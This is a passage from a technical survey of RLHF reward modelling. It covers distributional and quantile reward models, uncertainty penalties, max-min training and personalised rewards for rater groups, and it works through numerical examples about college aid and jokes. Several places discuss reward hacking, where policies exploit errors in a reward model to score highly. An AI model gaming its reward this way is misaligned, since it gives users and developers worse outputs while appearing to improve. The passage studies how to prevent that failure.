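Training for the quantile τ multiplies each error by τ when the real rating is above the prediction and by 1 − τ when it is below. For the 0.05 quantile, the penalty for predicting one point too high is 19 times the penalty for predicting one point too low, so the best prediction has only 5% of ratings below it. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution and can represent ratings that cluster into two groups.

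A second network reads the prompt, gives each attribute a weight, and combines the attributes:

Q(τ) = Σ_m g_m · Q_m(τ)

This step can hide conflict between attributes because it averages their quantiles. Suppose everyone rates an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weights. Every combined quantile is then 0.5, so the answer looks as uncontroversial as one that everyone rates 0.5 on both. A mixture of the two distributions would instead put half of the probability at 0 and half at 1. The method can therefore miss the kind of conflict that distributional preference learning was used to detect in HH-RLHF.

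Dorka trained one policy on the average of the predicted distribution and another on a measure that gives extra weight to low scores. Both reached a similar average reward, but the second policy's answers had higher predicted scores at the low quantiles. However, Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so a policy that exploited the model's errors would also have appeared to improve. Dorka left training on raw, conflicting labels to future work.

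A newer design replaces the fixed grid of quantiles with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) criticises normal distributions for having only one peak, categorical models for their coarse lists of scores, and quantile models for unstable extremes and for sometimes predicting quantiles in the wrong order. Its reward model starts from random noise and turns it into a score in several steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Repeating this with fresh noise produces a sample of scores, which can form any number of clusters.

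Wang and colleagues compared the samples with repeated human ratings and found that the predicted distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. The reward model can also learn from comparisons, but these contain no scores to imitate, so the researchers give the preferred response a target one point above the rejected one, with the two targets centred on zero. The distance between peaks in that version partly depends on this chosen margin, so it is a poor guide to how strongly people feel.

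### Overlap between distributions

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, return to normal distributions but keep the logistic formula. They predict the chance that one response beats another by averaging σ(z) over a normally distributed reward difference z. Because the logistic curve has a fixed width, multiplying all the means and spreads by the same factor now changes the predictions. The win rate for a single pair still can't determine both the mean and the spread of the difference. For example, a mean difference of 0.85 with no spread and a mean difference of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 3 both give the first response about a 70% chance of winning.

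The more distinctive part of the method is its measure of uncertainty. The researchers argue that a standard deviation means little without knowing how far apart the means are, so they calculate how much each answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²)))

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1. The uncertainty of an answer is its average overlap with a large set of earlier answers.

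In one test, a growing share of the training labels was reversed. Uncertainty, measured by the overlap between predicted reward distributions, rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, since a dataset with every label reversed is consistent. An ensemble's disagreement didn't follow this pattern. However, overlap also increases when the distributions' means move closer together, and random labels push all the means together. The result would therefore look similar even if the predicted spreads had not changed.

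In another test, uncertainty was higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary English chat, which the reward model had learned better. The researchers present the two results as evidence that they can detect both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But because the same number rises in both cases, a developer can't tell from it alone whether to collect more data or to consider conflicting wishes.

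Overlap can also be low for suspicious answers, because a policy that exploits an error in the reward model obtains an exceptionally high reward. Suppose typical answers have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of only 0.14 with them, so it counts as unusually certain.

The method still did well in training. Sun and colleagues subtracted ten times the overlap from the reward and optimised a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. They measured win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The policy's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps with an ordinary reward model. Ensembles of five reached between 47.0% and 50.3%. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked less well than subtracting the overlap.

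### Confidence intervals for a shared reward

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate a different kind of range. Their model is one of those mentioned earlier that give everyone the same reward and each rater a reliability factor:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( k(x) · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) )

Here x describes the rater, for example by age or education, and k(x) is that rater's reliability. Doubling every k and halving every reward would change nothing, so the researchers fix part of k in advance. They then derive a confidence interval for each response's reward.

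The interval describes estimation uncertainty and narrows towards zero width as comparisons accumulate. In simulations, the 95% intervals for the model's parameters had an average length of 2.55 with 200 comparisons and 1.26 with 600, and they contained the true value about 95% of the time in both cases. The researchers use the lower end of the interval to choose among candidate answers in best-of-n sampling.

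The interval can be narrow even when raters disagree completely. Suppose two equally large groups want opposite things, and the developer fixes the first group's reliability at 1. The best fit gives the second group a reliability of −1, which treats its votes as evidence for the opposite of what its members chose. With enough data, the method would produce a very narrow interval around a reward that reflects only the first group's preferences. Fixing the second group's reliability at 1 instead would reverse every reward.

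Liu and colleagues measure the reward model's uncertainty, which distributional reward models ignore, but not the disagreement among raters that those models try to measure. A developer could estimate both by training an ensemble of distributional reward models on different random samples of the data.

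## Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

If developers can estimate how uncertain a reward is, they can lower the rewards of uncertain answers before training the policy. Researchers call this pessimism. *From Curiosity to Caution* states that in best-of-n sampling, the adjusted reward, r − λ · uncertainty, should not exceed the true reward but should stay close to it for good answers.

That aim makes sense only if every answer has one true reward. If an answer's scores vary because people want different things, there is no single value to stay below, and the choice of penalty affects whose wishes count.

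### One formula behind three rules

The mean, the minimum and the penalised mean look like three unrelated ways of combining an ensemble's scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all of them from one formula. They replace an answer's single reward with a distribution p of possible rewards and imagine an adversary who can swap p for a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two, so the adjusted reward is

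r̃ = the smallest possible value of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

For any Q, this sum equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], where Q* is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). The algebra is the same as for the optimal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The KL term is zero when Q equals Q*, which leaves

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2, so the mean is 1.2. At β = 1, the adversary does best by raising the weight of the low scores from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average reward to −1.73. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives an adjusted reward of −0.46.

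When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the adjusted reward approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are almost free. All the weight then moves to the lowest score, and the adjusted reward approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula can be written as a series:

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

If p is a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The penalised mean is then exactly right, with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation, and the example shows how badly it can fail. (The sample variance of the ten scores is 2.84.)

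| β | Exact adjusted reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At β = 0.25 the variance formula gives the answer a reward of −4.49, although no model scored it below −2. The exact formula never gives a reward below the lowest score.

The three rules also affect the policy differently. If the same β sets the KL penalty, training on one model's score r multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(r/β). At β = 1, that factor is 7.4 for the eight favourable models and 0.14 for the other two. Training on the mean score uses the geometric mean of the ten factors, which is 3.3, so the answer becomes more common. Training on r̃ uses their harmonic mean, which the two small factors pull down to 0.63, so the answer becomes rarer.

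Hahami and colleagues use one β for both purposes to keep things simple, but a developer could use a different value for each. They also derive an optimistic formula, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument. This formula raises the reward of answers whose reward is uncertain, so the preference for pessimism comes from the fear of reward hacking and not from the mathematics alone.

The variance is hard to estimate. With five models, the estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true value. The researchers still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate. Their argument is based on derivations, and the evidence from training comes from other work.

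### Penalising answers unlike the training data

An ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead. The model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, e, and its last layer multiplies e by a list of weights to produce the score. The uncertainty is

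U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum runs over all the answers in the preference data, b sets the overall scale, and λ here is a small constant that keeps M invertible. An answer that resembles many training answers has a low U. For example, if λ is 1 and e has length 1, U is b when the data contains nothing similar and b/10 when it contains 99 answers with the same e.

M depends only on the answers that people voted on, not on the votes. An answer that split a thousand raters evenly therefore gets the same M as one they all liked. U measures how thinly the data covers an answer, so contested answers avoid a large penalty if they are common in the data. A small group's answers may still get a large penalty because the data contains few like them.

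The method, called AdvPO, looks for the one set of last-layer weights, within a plausible range, that gives the policy's answers the lowest average reward, instead of subtracting U from each answer's reward. Suppose the model is unsure whether formality is good or bad, and the policy writes formal and casual answers equally often. Subtracting U would penalise both kinds. But no single set of weights can make both formality and informality bad, so AdvPO's average penalty for this doubt is zero. The researchers proved that AdvPO is less pessimistic in general. AdvPO also subtracts the reward of good reference answers, so that only doubts about the difference between the policy's answers and the reference answers count.

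With a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, ordinary PPO overoptimised, while AdvPO largely avoided doing so. The researchers then trained on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, with ties left out.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
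| PPO with reference answers | 36% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| U subtracted from each answer's reward | 36% to 25% | 67% to 30% |
| Variance penalty from three smaller models | 43% to 31% | 77% to 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 37% to 31% | 74% to 17% |

Much of the advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers, since the margin over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO gets them too. The pessimism still provides a smaller benefit.

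### Dividing by the variance

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* measured how much ten identically trained reward models disagreed on a standard test. The models were ten output layers on one frozen network, and they scored answers on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance in their scores.

| Test questions | Score of the preferred answer | Preferred score minus rejected score |
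|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale. But most of the spread disappears when one score is subtracted from the other, especially for reasoning. The models' scores differed mainly in their zero point, so a penalty based on raw scores would largely reflect that difference.

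The paper defines risk as the chance that training leaves a policy no better than before by the true reward. For small changes to the policy and normally distributed errors, it proves that the update with the lowest risk divides by the variance instead of subtracting it:

score = (r − c)/σ²

Here c is the average reward of the answers to the prompt, with more weight on answers with a small variance. An uncertain answer with an average reward gets a score near zero, so training barely changes how common it is, whereas subtracting the variance would make it rarer.

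The researchers tested an approximate version with PPO, computing rewards with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had twenty output layers. With the loosest KL limit, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy ended up no better than its starting point in 64% of cases under ordinary PPO, 62% with a variance penalty and 5% with division. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 38%, 37% and 25%, and under tight limits the three methods hardly differed.

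The variance penalty may have failed because it was too weak. Its λ of 0.1 is the value that Hahami and colleagues' formula gives for β = 5. But a stronger penalty did worse in the paper's artificial problems. With 100 possible answers, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk from 20% to 33%, while dividing by the variance instead gave a risk of 7%. Dividing needs a decent estimate of the variance. In another artificial test, dividing by a variance estimated from three reward models gave a risk of 5.2%, compared with 3.4% when the policy ignored uncertainty.

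### Training on the lowest score

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, used the minimum but softened it. Their reward model has five output heads on a shared network, and each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The prediction of the most confident head serves as the nominal reward. The policy is trained on

w · nominal reward + (1 − w) · lowest reward

They consider using the lowest reward alone too conservative, because it tends to produce mediocre results everywhere. In tests with Llama-3-8B on general benchmarks, average accuracy after 200 steps was 1.0% higher than with ordinary training at w = 0.4 and 1.4% higher at w = 0.6. After 800 steps, by which point ordinary training had begun to damage some abilities, the gains were 2.4% and 2.0%.

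Yan and colleagues trained one policy on the highest of the five scores and another on the lowest to see whether overrating answers is worse than underrating them. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. They suggest that a prompt usually has many good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, whereas a policy that pursues a bad answer may keep getting worse.

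This argument is good for questions where any correct answer will do, but much weaker when people need different things. If a policy stops mentioning the Pell Grant, its remaining answers don't give low-income students an equally useful substitute. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics and common sense, so they couldn't measure this loss.

### Treating rater disagreement as unreliability

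The penalties so far are meant for the reward model's own errors. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds disagreement between raters. With the paper's standard settings, the adjusted value of an action is

adjusted value = mean value/(1 + σ_model + σ_raters)

where σ_model is the standard deviation across an ensemble and σ_raters is the standard deviation of the raters' scores. The method assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong when either is large.

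Singha tested discounting uncertain rewards on small control tasks without language models. In a grid world, an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 while avoiding traps that gave a misleading reward of 4. On the largest grid, discounting cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. On the smallest grid, the baseline agent entered the trap 16.2 times on average. Discounting by model disagreement alone reduced this to 4, by rater disagreement alone to 9, and by both together to about 0. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting the reward gave an average of 13.5.

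Singha simulated the three raters and programmed one to give much noisier scores at the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement was a reliable sign of danger by design. The agent may also have avoided the traps without completing the task. Its true return on the smallest grid was −4.0, up from −19.8 for the baseline, but an agent that wandered for the full 40 steps without reaching anything would get the same score. In two simulated walking tasks, the method kept returns near those of a stable reference gait, while other algorithms got much higher returns, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator.

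The formula also raises the scores of bad actions, because dividing a negative value moves it towards zero. An action with a mean of −2 and a total uncertainty of 3, for example, gets −0.5. Singha's guarantee that more uncertainty means a lower score covers only positive values.

### Applying the penalty to people

All these experiments used a single standard of success and reported no separate results for groups of people. The college-aid example shows what a penalty can do when the spread in rewards comes from differences between people. In that example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the rest, and not mentioning it is worth 0. Suppose a distributional reward model has learned these values exactly. The table shows how different rules score mentioning the grant, and how often a policy that originally mentioned it half the time would do so after training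 at β = 1.

| Reward used for training | Reward for mentioning the grant | Mentions after training | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 77% | 0.92 |
| Exact pessimistic formula | −0.78 | 31% | 0.38 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 27% | 0.32 |
| Mean − variance/(2β) | −8.48 | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| Optimistic formula | 8.39 | 99.98% | 1.20 |

All three pessimistic rules leave average utility below the 0.60 it had before training. The reward model contains no error here, so the penalty has nothing to correct. It lowers the reward for the low-income students' favourite answer only because those students are present.

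Making the grant more valuable wouldn't help. In the exact formula, exp(−r/β) is already almost zero for the low-income students, so a larger gain barely changes the result. If β is below about 4.5, no gain to 20% of users can outweigh a loss of 1 to the other 80%. In the variance formula, a larger gain even lowers the reward, because a bigger benefit to a minority increases the variance. If the grant were worth 20 to low-income students instead of 10, its reward would fall from −8.5 to −32.

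Methods that divide the reward by a measure of uncertainty penalize the grant answer less. Its utility has a standard deviation of 4.4 across users, so Singha's formula gives it an adjusted value of 1.2/5.4 = 0.22, which is still higher than the value of not mentioning the grant. But it would score below a bland answer worth 0.5 to everyone, even though its average utility is more than twice as high. The variance-weighted score from the risk paper is also slightly positive for the grant answer, at about 0.06. The trained model would then mention the grant a little more often than before, and low-income students would keep what they had but miss most of the possible improvement.

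### When pessimism protects a minority

A defender of pessimism can reply that it also blocks answers that a minority finds seriously harmful. Suppose an answer gives detailed advice on eating as little as possible. It is worth 1 to the 80% of users who are mildly interested and −10 to the 20% who are prone to eating disorders. Because 80% prefer it to an answer worth 0 to everyone, a pooled reward model trained on error-free comparisons would give it a reward of 1.39 relative to that answer. At β = 1, the pessimistic formula gives it −8.39.

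Using the mean would also reject that answer, but sometimes only the pessimistic formula protects the minority. In the jokes example, joking answers have the higher mean, but the pessimistic formula gives them −1.80, so the polite ones win. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a low quantile to reject harmful responses for the same reason.

So pessimism gives heavy weight to a minority's losses and very little to its gains. Whether a change counts as a loss or a gain depends on the starting point. The college-aid calculation measures everyone's utility from the silent answer. If students who can't pay for college instead start at −10 and rise to 0 with the grant, while high-income students start at 0 and drop to −1, each student gains or loses exactly as much as before. But at β = 1, the pessimistic reward is now −8.39 for silence and −0.86 for mentioning the grant, so mentioning it is strongly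 favored. Comparisons can't show which version is right, because they don't fix a common zero point for different groups.

Economists use the same formula, called the Kolm-Pollak function, to measure social welfare. A smaller β gives more weight to people who are badly off. So when p describes people, r̃ is a rule about fairness, and calling it caution hides a moral choice. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this choice explicitly in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They learn a reward model for each person and combine the models with a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory.

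A well-known argument supports using the plain average instead. As Aouad and colleagues explain, the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that these assumptions lead to adding up utilities: individuals and society both make consistent choices between gambles, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Someone who accepts these assumptions has no reason to penalise differences between people. Giving priority to the worst off means rejecting at least one of them, but it still requires knowing who the worst off are, which the spread of scores for a single answer doesn't reveal.

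### What a designer needs to know about the spread

Before applying a penalty, a designer needs to know how much of the spread would disappear with more data. An ensemble of distributional reward models can give an estimate. If each member predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, the total variance of an answer's reward is

total variance = average of s² + variance of μ across members

The first part comes mainly from differences between people, and the second mainly from limited data. Suppose every member estimates a variance of 19.36 across users for the grant answer, and the members' estimates of its mean have a standard deviation of 0.3. At β = 1, penalising the total variance would give the answer a reward of about −8.5. Penalising only the second part would give it a reward of 1.16, and the chatbot would learn to mention the grant.

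Published uncertainty measures differ in what they measure. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report their own uncertainty, defines the models' upper and lower bounds to include only the uncertainty that comes from a finite dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds its estimates from predicted quantiles, adjusts them to guarantee a chosen level of coverage, and feeds them into GRPO. If an interval has to cover individual people's judgements, it will stay wide wherever people disagree, and a penalty based on its width will keep lowering the reward for contested answers however much data the developer collects.

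The designer also needs to check that the scores share a zero point. If the spread in scores comes from disagreement between people, the designer has to find out who is on each side, how much they stand to gain or lose, and from what starting point.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separates the statistical question of what each group prefers from the moral question of how to weigh the groups. The method assumes that the data records which group made each comparison. It estimates each group's rewards, allows for the error in each estimate, and then combines the groups using a rule the designer has chosen, such as the sum, product or minimum of their utilities.

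A simplified version of this method changes the result for the grant. Suppose the estimate for high-income students is −1 with a standard error of 0.1, and the estimate for low-income students is 10 with a standard error of 1. Subtracting two standard errors from each gives −1.2 and 8. The weighted average is 0.64, so mentioning the grant still scores higher than leaving it out.

If only a few low-income students had answered, and the standard error for their group was therefore 3, the cautious estimate for them would be 4 and the average would be −0.16. The grant would lose again, so even a penalty meant only to account for missing data is largest for the group that supplied the least. But in this case the company could fix the problem by asking more low-income students.

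## Separate reward models for separate groups

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* assumes that the data records each rater's group, but few preference datasets do. *MaxMin-RLHF* groups raters who make similar choices, trains a reward model for each group, and trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off.

### Finding the groups

The paper first proves that a single reward model can't be right for everyone. Suppose a group makes up a share η of raters, and ε measures how much its choices differ from other people's. A policy trained on the pooled reward then falls short of the group's own best policy by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η). This minimum shortfall is largest for small groups with unusual tastes. It remains even with unlimited data, so it comes from training on the wrong target rather than from estimation error. The researchers call this an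 impossibility result, but a single policy could still be good for every group, even though it can't be the best possible one for each.

To find the groups, the researchers use expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded picks most probable.
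2. Retrain each reward model on the picks of its own raters.

The data has to show which picks came from the same person, but it needn't contain anything else about that person. The policy is then trained on this objective, where r_u is the reward model of group u:

maximise the minimum over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and trains the policy on that group's reward.

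In the jokes example, group B loses whenever the policy jokes, so the max-min policy is what developers would get by training on B's reward alone. At β = 0.5, it writes polite answers 98% of the time and gives each group a utility of 1.96. Training on the pooled reward gave group A a utility of 2.77 and group B 0.64.

### How the policies served each group

In a small test, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for two simulated groups of raters. The larger group, 80% of raters, wanted positive reviews, and the rest wanted short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored the smaller group's preference for short ones, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

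A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with conflicting preferences and later judged the trained policies by each group's preferences. The table shows results for one of three pairs of groups. The win rates are against the original model, so a rate below 50% means training made the answers worse by that group's standards.

| Training | Reward model accuracy, larger group | Reward model accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
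|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven percentage points. But across the three pairs of groups, the smaller group's win rate was below 50% in eight of the nine unbalanced runs, while the larger group's was above 50% in all nine.

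The smaller group often ended up worse off than before training. This is closer to a badly chosen target, as in the college-aid example, than to reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because a reward model that matches the group's preferences only 42% of the time was never a reasonable proxy for them.

The max-min policy scored between 54.5% and 60.0% for all six groups. But its clustering started from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where it gained 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. Because GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the final judgements, the judgements work like a gold reward for each group, though only at the end of training.

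### When the worst-off group is small

Max-min training with a KL penalty gives the same policy as training on a particular weighted average of the groups' rewards. The weights are the ones that make the best achievable result as low as possible, and they don't depend on the groups' sizes. A group with 1% of the raters can therefore have a weight as high as 1, instead of the 0.01 it would have in an average weighted by size.

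Any errors in that group's reward model get the same weight. If their standard deviation is 1.0, they add an error of only 0.01 to the size-weighted average, but up to 1.0 to the reward that the max-min policy maximises.

Small groups are also likely to have the largest errors. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses a bound on a group's estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. The bound for a group that supplies 1% of the data is therefore about ten times the bound for the full dataset. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, hypothesises that when developers optimise several reward models together, the least accurate ones are the most prone to hacking.

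Clustering raters can make matters worse when each rater has made only a few comparisons. Suppose the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, and raters choose their own group's favourite answer 75% of the time. Even if both reward models are already correct, clustering on three comparisons per rater would put 16% of raters in the wrong group. About 65% of the raters in the minority's group would then be majority raters, and its reward model would learn largely from them. With 15 comparisons per rater, only about 2% would be in the wrong group.

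*SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The max-min policy served the minority worse as the minority's share of raters fell, and it brought the two groups close to parity only when that share reached about 20%.

Their remedy assumes that groups share some preferences. The reward model learns a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons, and each group has only its own short list of weights on those features. They still train the policy by max-min. The table shows the minority's average gold reward in two tasks. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mostly wanted ones that ask guiding questions.

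| Minority's share of raters | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min policies trained directly on the gold rewards scored 0.81 and 0.41, so errors in the learned rewards hurt the minority in every case. Sharing features reduced this harm when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, sharing did slightly worse than separate models once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared features fitted the minority's tastes less well than its own model did. The separate models did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so a shortage of data can't fully explain their results.

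These are among the few results that compare a group's true utility under learned and gold rewards. But they don't include scores during training, so they don't show whether a policy exploited errors in the minority's reward or never learned what the minority wanted.

### The missing zero point

Max-min has another weakness that more data can't fix. The algorithm compares rewards across groups to find the worst-off group, but adding a constant to all of one group's rewards would fit its raters' choices equally well.

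In the college-aid example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to high-income students and 10 to low-income students, and not mentioning it is worth 0 to both. If the policy mentions the grant with probability q, the groups' average rewards are −q and 10q. The max-min policy maximizes the lower average, which is −q, so without a KL penalty it never mentions the grant.

Adding 1 to both of the high-income group's rewards changes that group's average to 1 − q. The lower of the two groups' averages is highest when 1 − q = 10q, so the policy mentions the grant one time in 11. The table gives the results for other constants, with utilities on the original scale.

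| Added to high-income rewards | Chance of telling | Average utility | Low-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 0.60 | 5.00 | −0.50 |
| 11 | 100% | 1.20 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

All four rows fit the students' choices equally well, so an accident of training could decide whether low-income students hear about the grant.

*SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that comparisons leave an additive constant undetermined in each group's rewards, and relies on its linear reward formula to make the groups comparable. It also proves that the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy spreads its probability most evenly over responses. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing that group's best policy, so the result can hold only if something else fixes the constants.

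One option is to measure each group's gain from the reference policy. If the rewards are accurate, max-min then guarantees that no group ends up worse off, because leaving the policy unchanged gives every group a gain of zero. In the jokes example without a KL penalty, the result is 95% polite answers and 5% jokes, and both groups gain 1.0. In the college-aid example, the policy doesn't change, because any change would hurt at least one group. However, a group that the reference policy already serves badly gets no extra help.

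Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. When they trained policies for many users at once, the learned rewards had very different scales for different users, which made training harder. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the grant example, a max-min policy with these rewards would mention the grant half the time. Like Borda counts, though, these rewards carry little information about how strongly people feel.

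The constants don't matter if the developer maximises an average of the groups' rewards, but maximising the minimum or the product requires zero points that comparisons don't supply. Zhong and colleagues proved that estimation error shrinks at the same rate under all three rules, so the speed of learning gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Giving groups different answers

The groups in these examples conflict because the policy has to treat everybody alike. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user and doesn't fit a reward model. It aims for a policy such that no group clearly prefers any fixed mix of responses over it. The algorithm compares each group's result with that group's own best option, so it doesn't need to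 identify which group is worst off.

Users can belong to several groups at once, such as women and nurses. A separate policy for every combination of ten groups could mean training 1,024 policies, each with very little data. The algorithm instead combines what it has learned about each of a user's groups. The error for each group shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from its members, so it tends to stay larger for small groups, which supply fewer comparisons.

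The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees gave 1.08 times as much utility as the policy did, compared with 1.28 times under Nash learning from human feedback. The test uses each group's real ratings to measure utility, which few other studies do. But a policy that can only choose among four coffees has little chance to find the kind of strange outputs that a language model might use to exploit errors.

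### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

Developers often don't know a user's groups. In variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, one network reads a few of a user's earlier choices and produces a probability distribution q over a list of numbers z, which describes the user's tastes. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximises

E[log P(the user's picks | z)] − KL(q(z | the user's earlier picks) ‖ p(z))

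The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps each user's description close to a standard distribution p(z), which limits how much the network can infer from a few choices.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users who judged answers either by helpfulness or by honesty, and removed the pairs of answers that both kinds of user agreed on. A reward model built on Llama-2-7B was 47% accurate without information about the user and 76% accurate with it. With four kinds of user and the much smaller GPT-2, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. The method still beat ordinary reward models when the researchers flipped a quarter of the user's earlier choices.

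*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes. For a new user, it keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the mixing weights. On image preferences with artificially added colour tastes, accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward. On real judgements of Reddit summaries, using five prototypes instead of one raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. The researchers point out that strict instructions and the screening of raters remove much of the disagreement from such datasets. They also found that modelling different tastes can reduce accuracy when there are too few comparisons per user.

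Rare types of user are harder to recognise. Suppose each of three survey questions has an answer that 80% of one type choose, but only 20% of other users choose. Someone who gives all three answers has a 94% chance of belonging to the type if it makes up 20% of the population, but only a 57% chance if it makes up 2%. A cautious system would therefore need more answers from people with unusual tastes before it served them properly.

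In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found large gaps of this kind when they tested several reward models on two datasets of simulated users. Minorities made up 15% of the population. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the users' choices.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
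| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Learned description of each user | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Specialist for the minority | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

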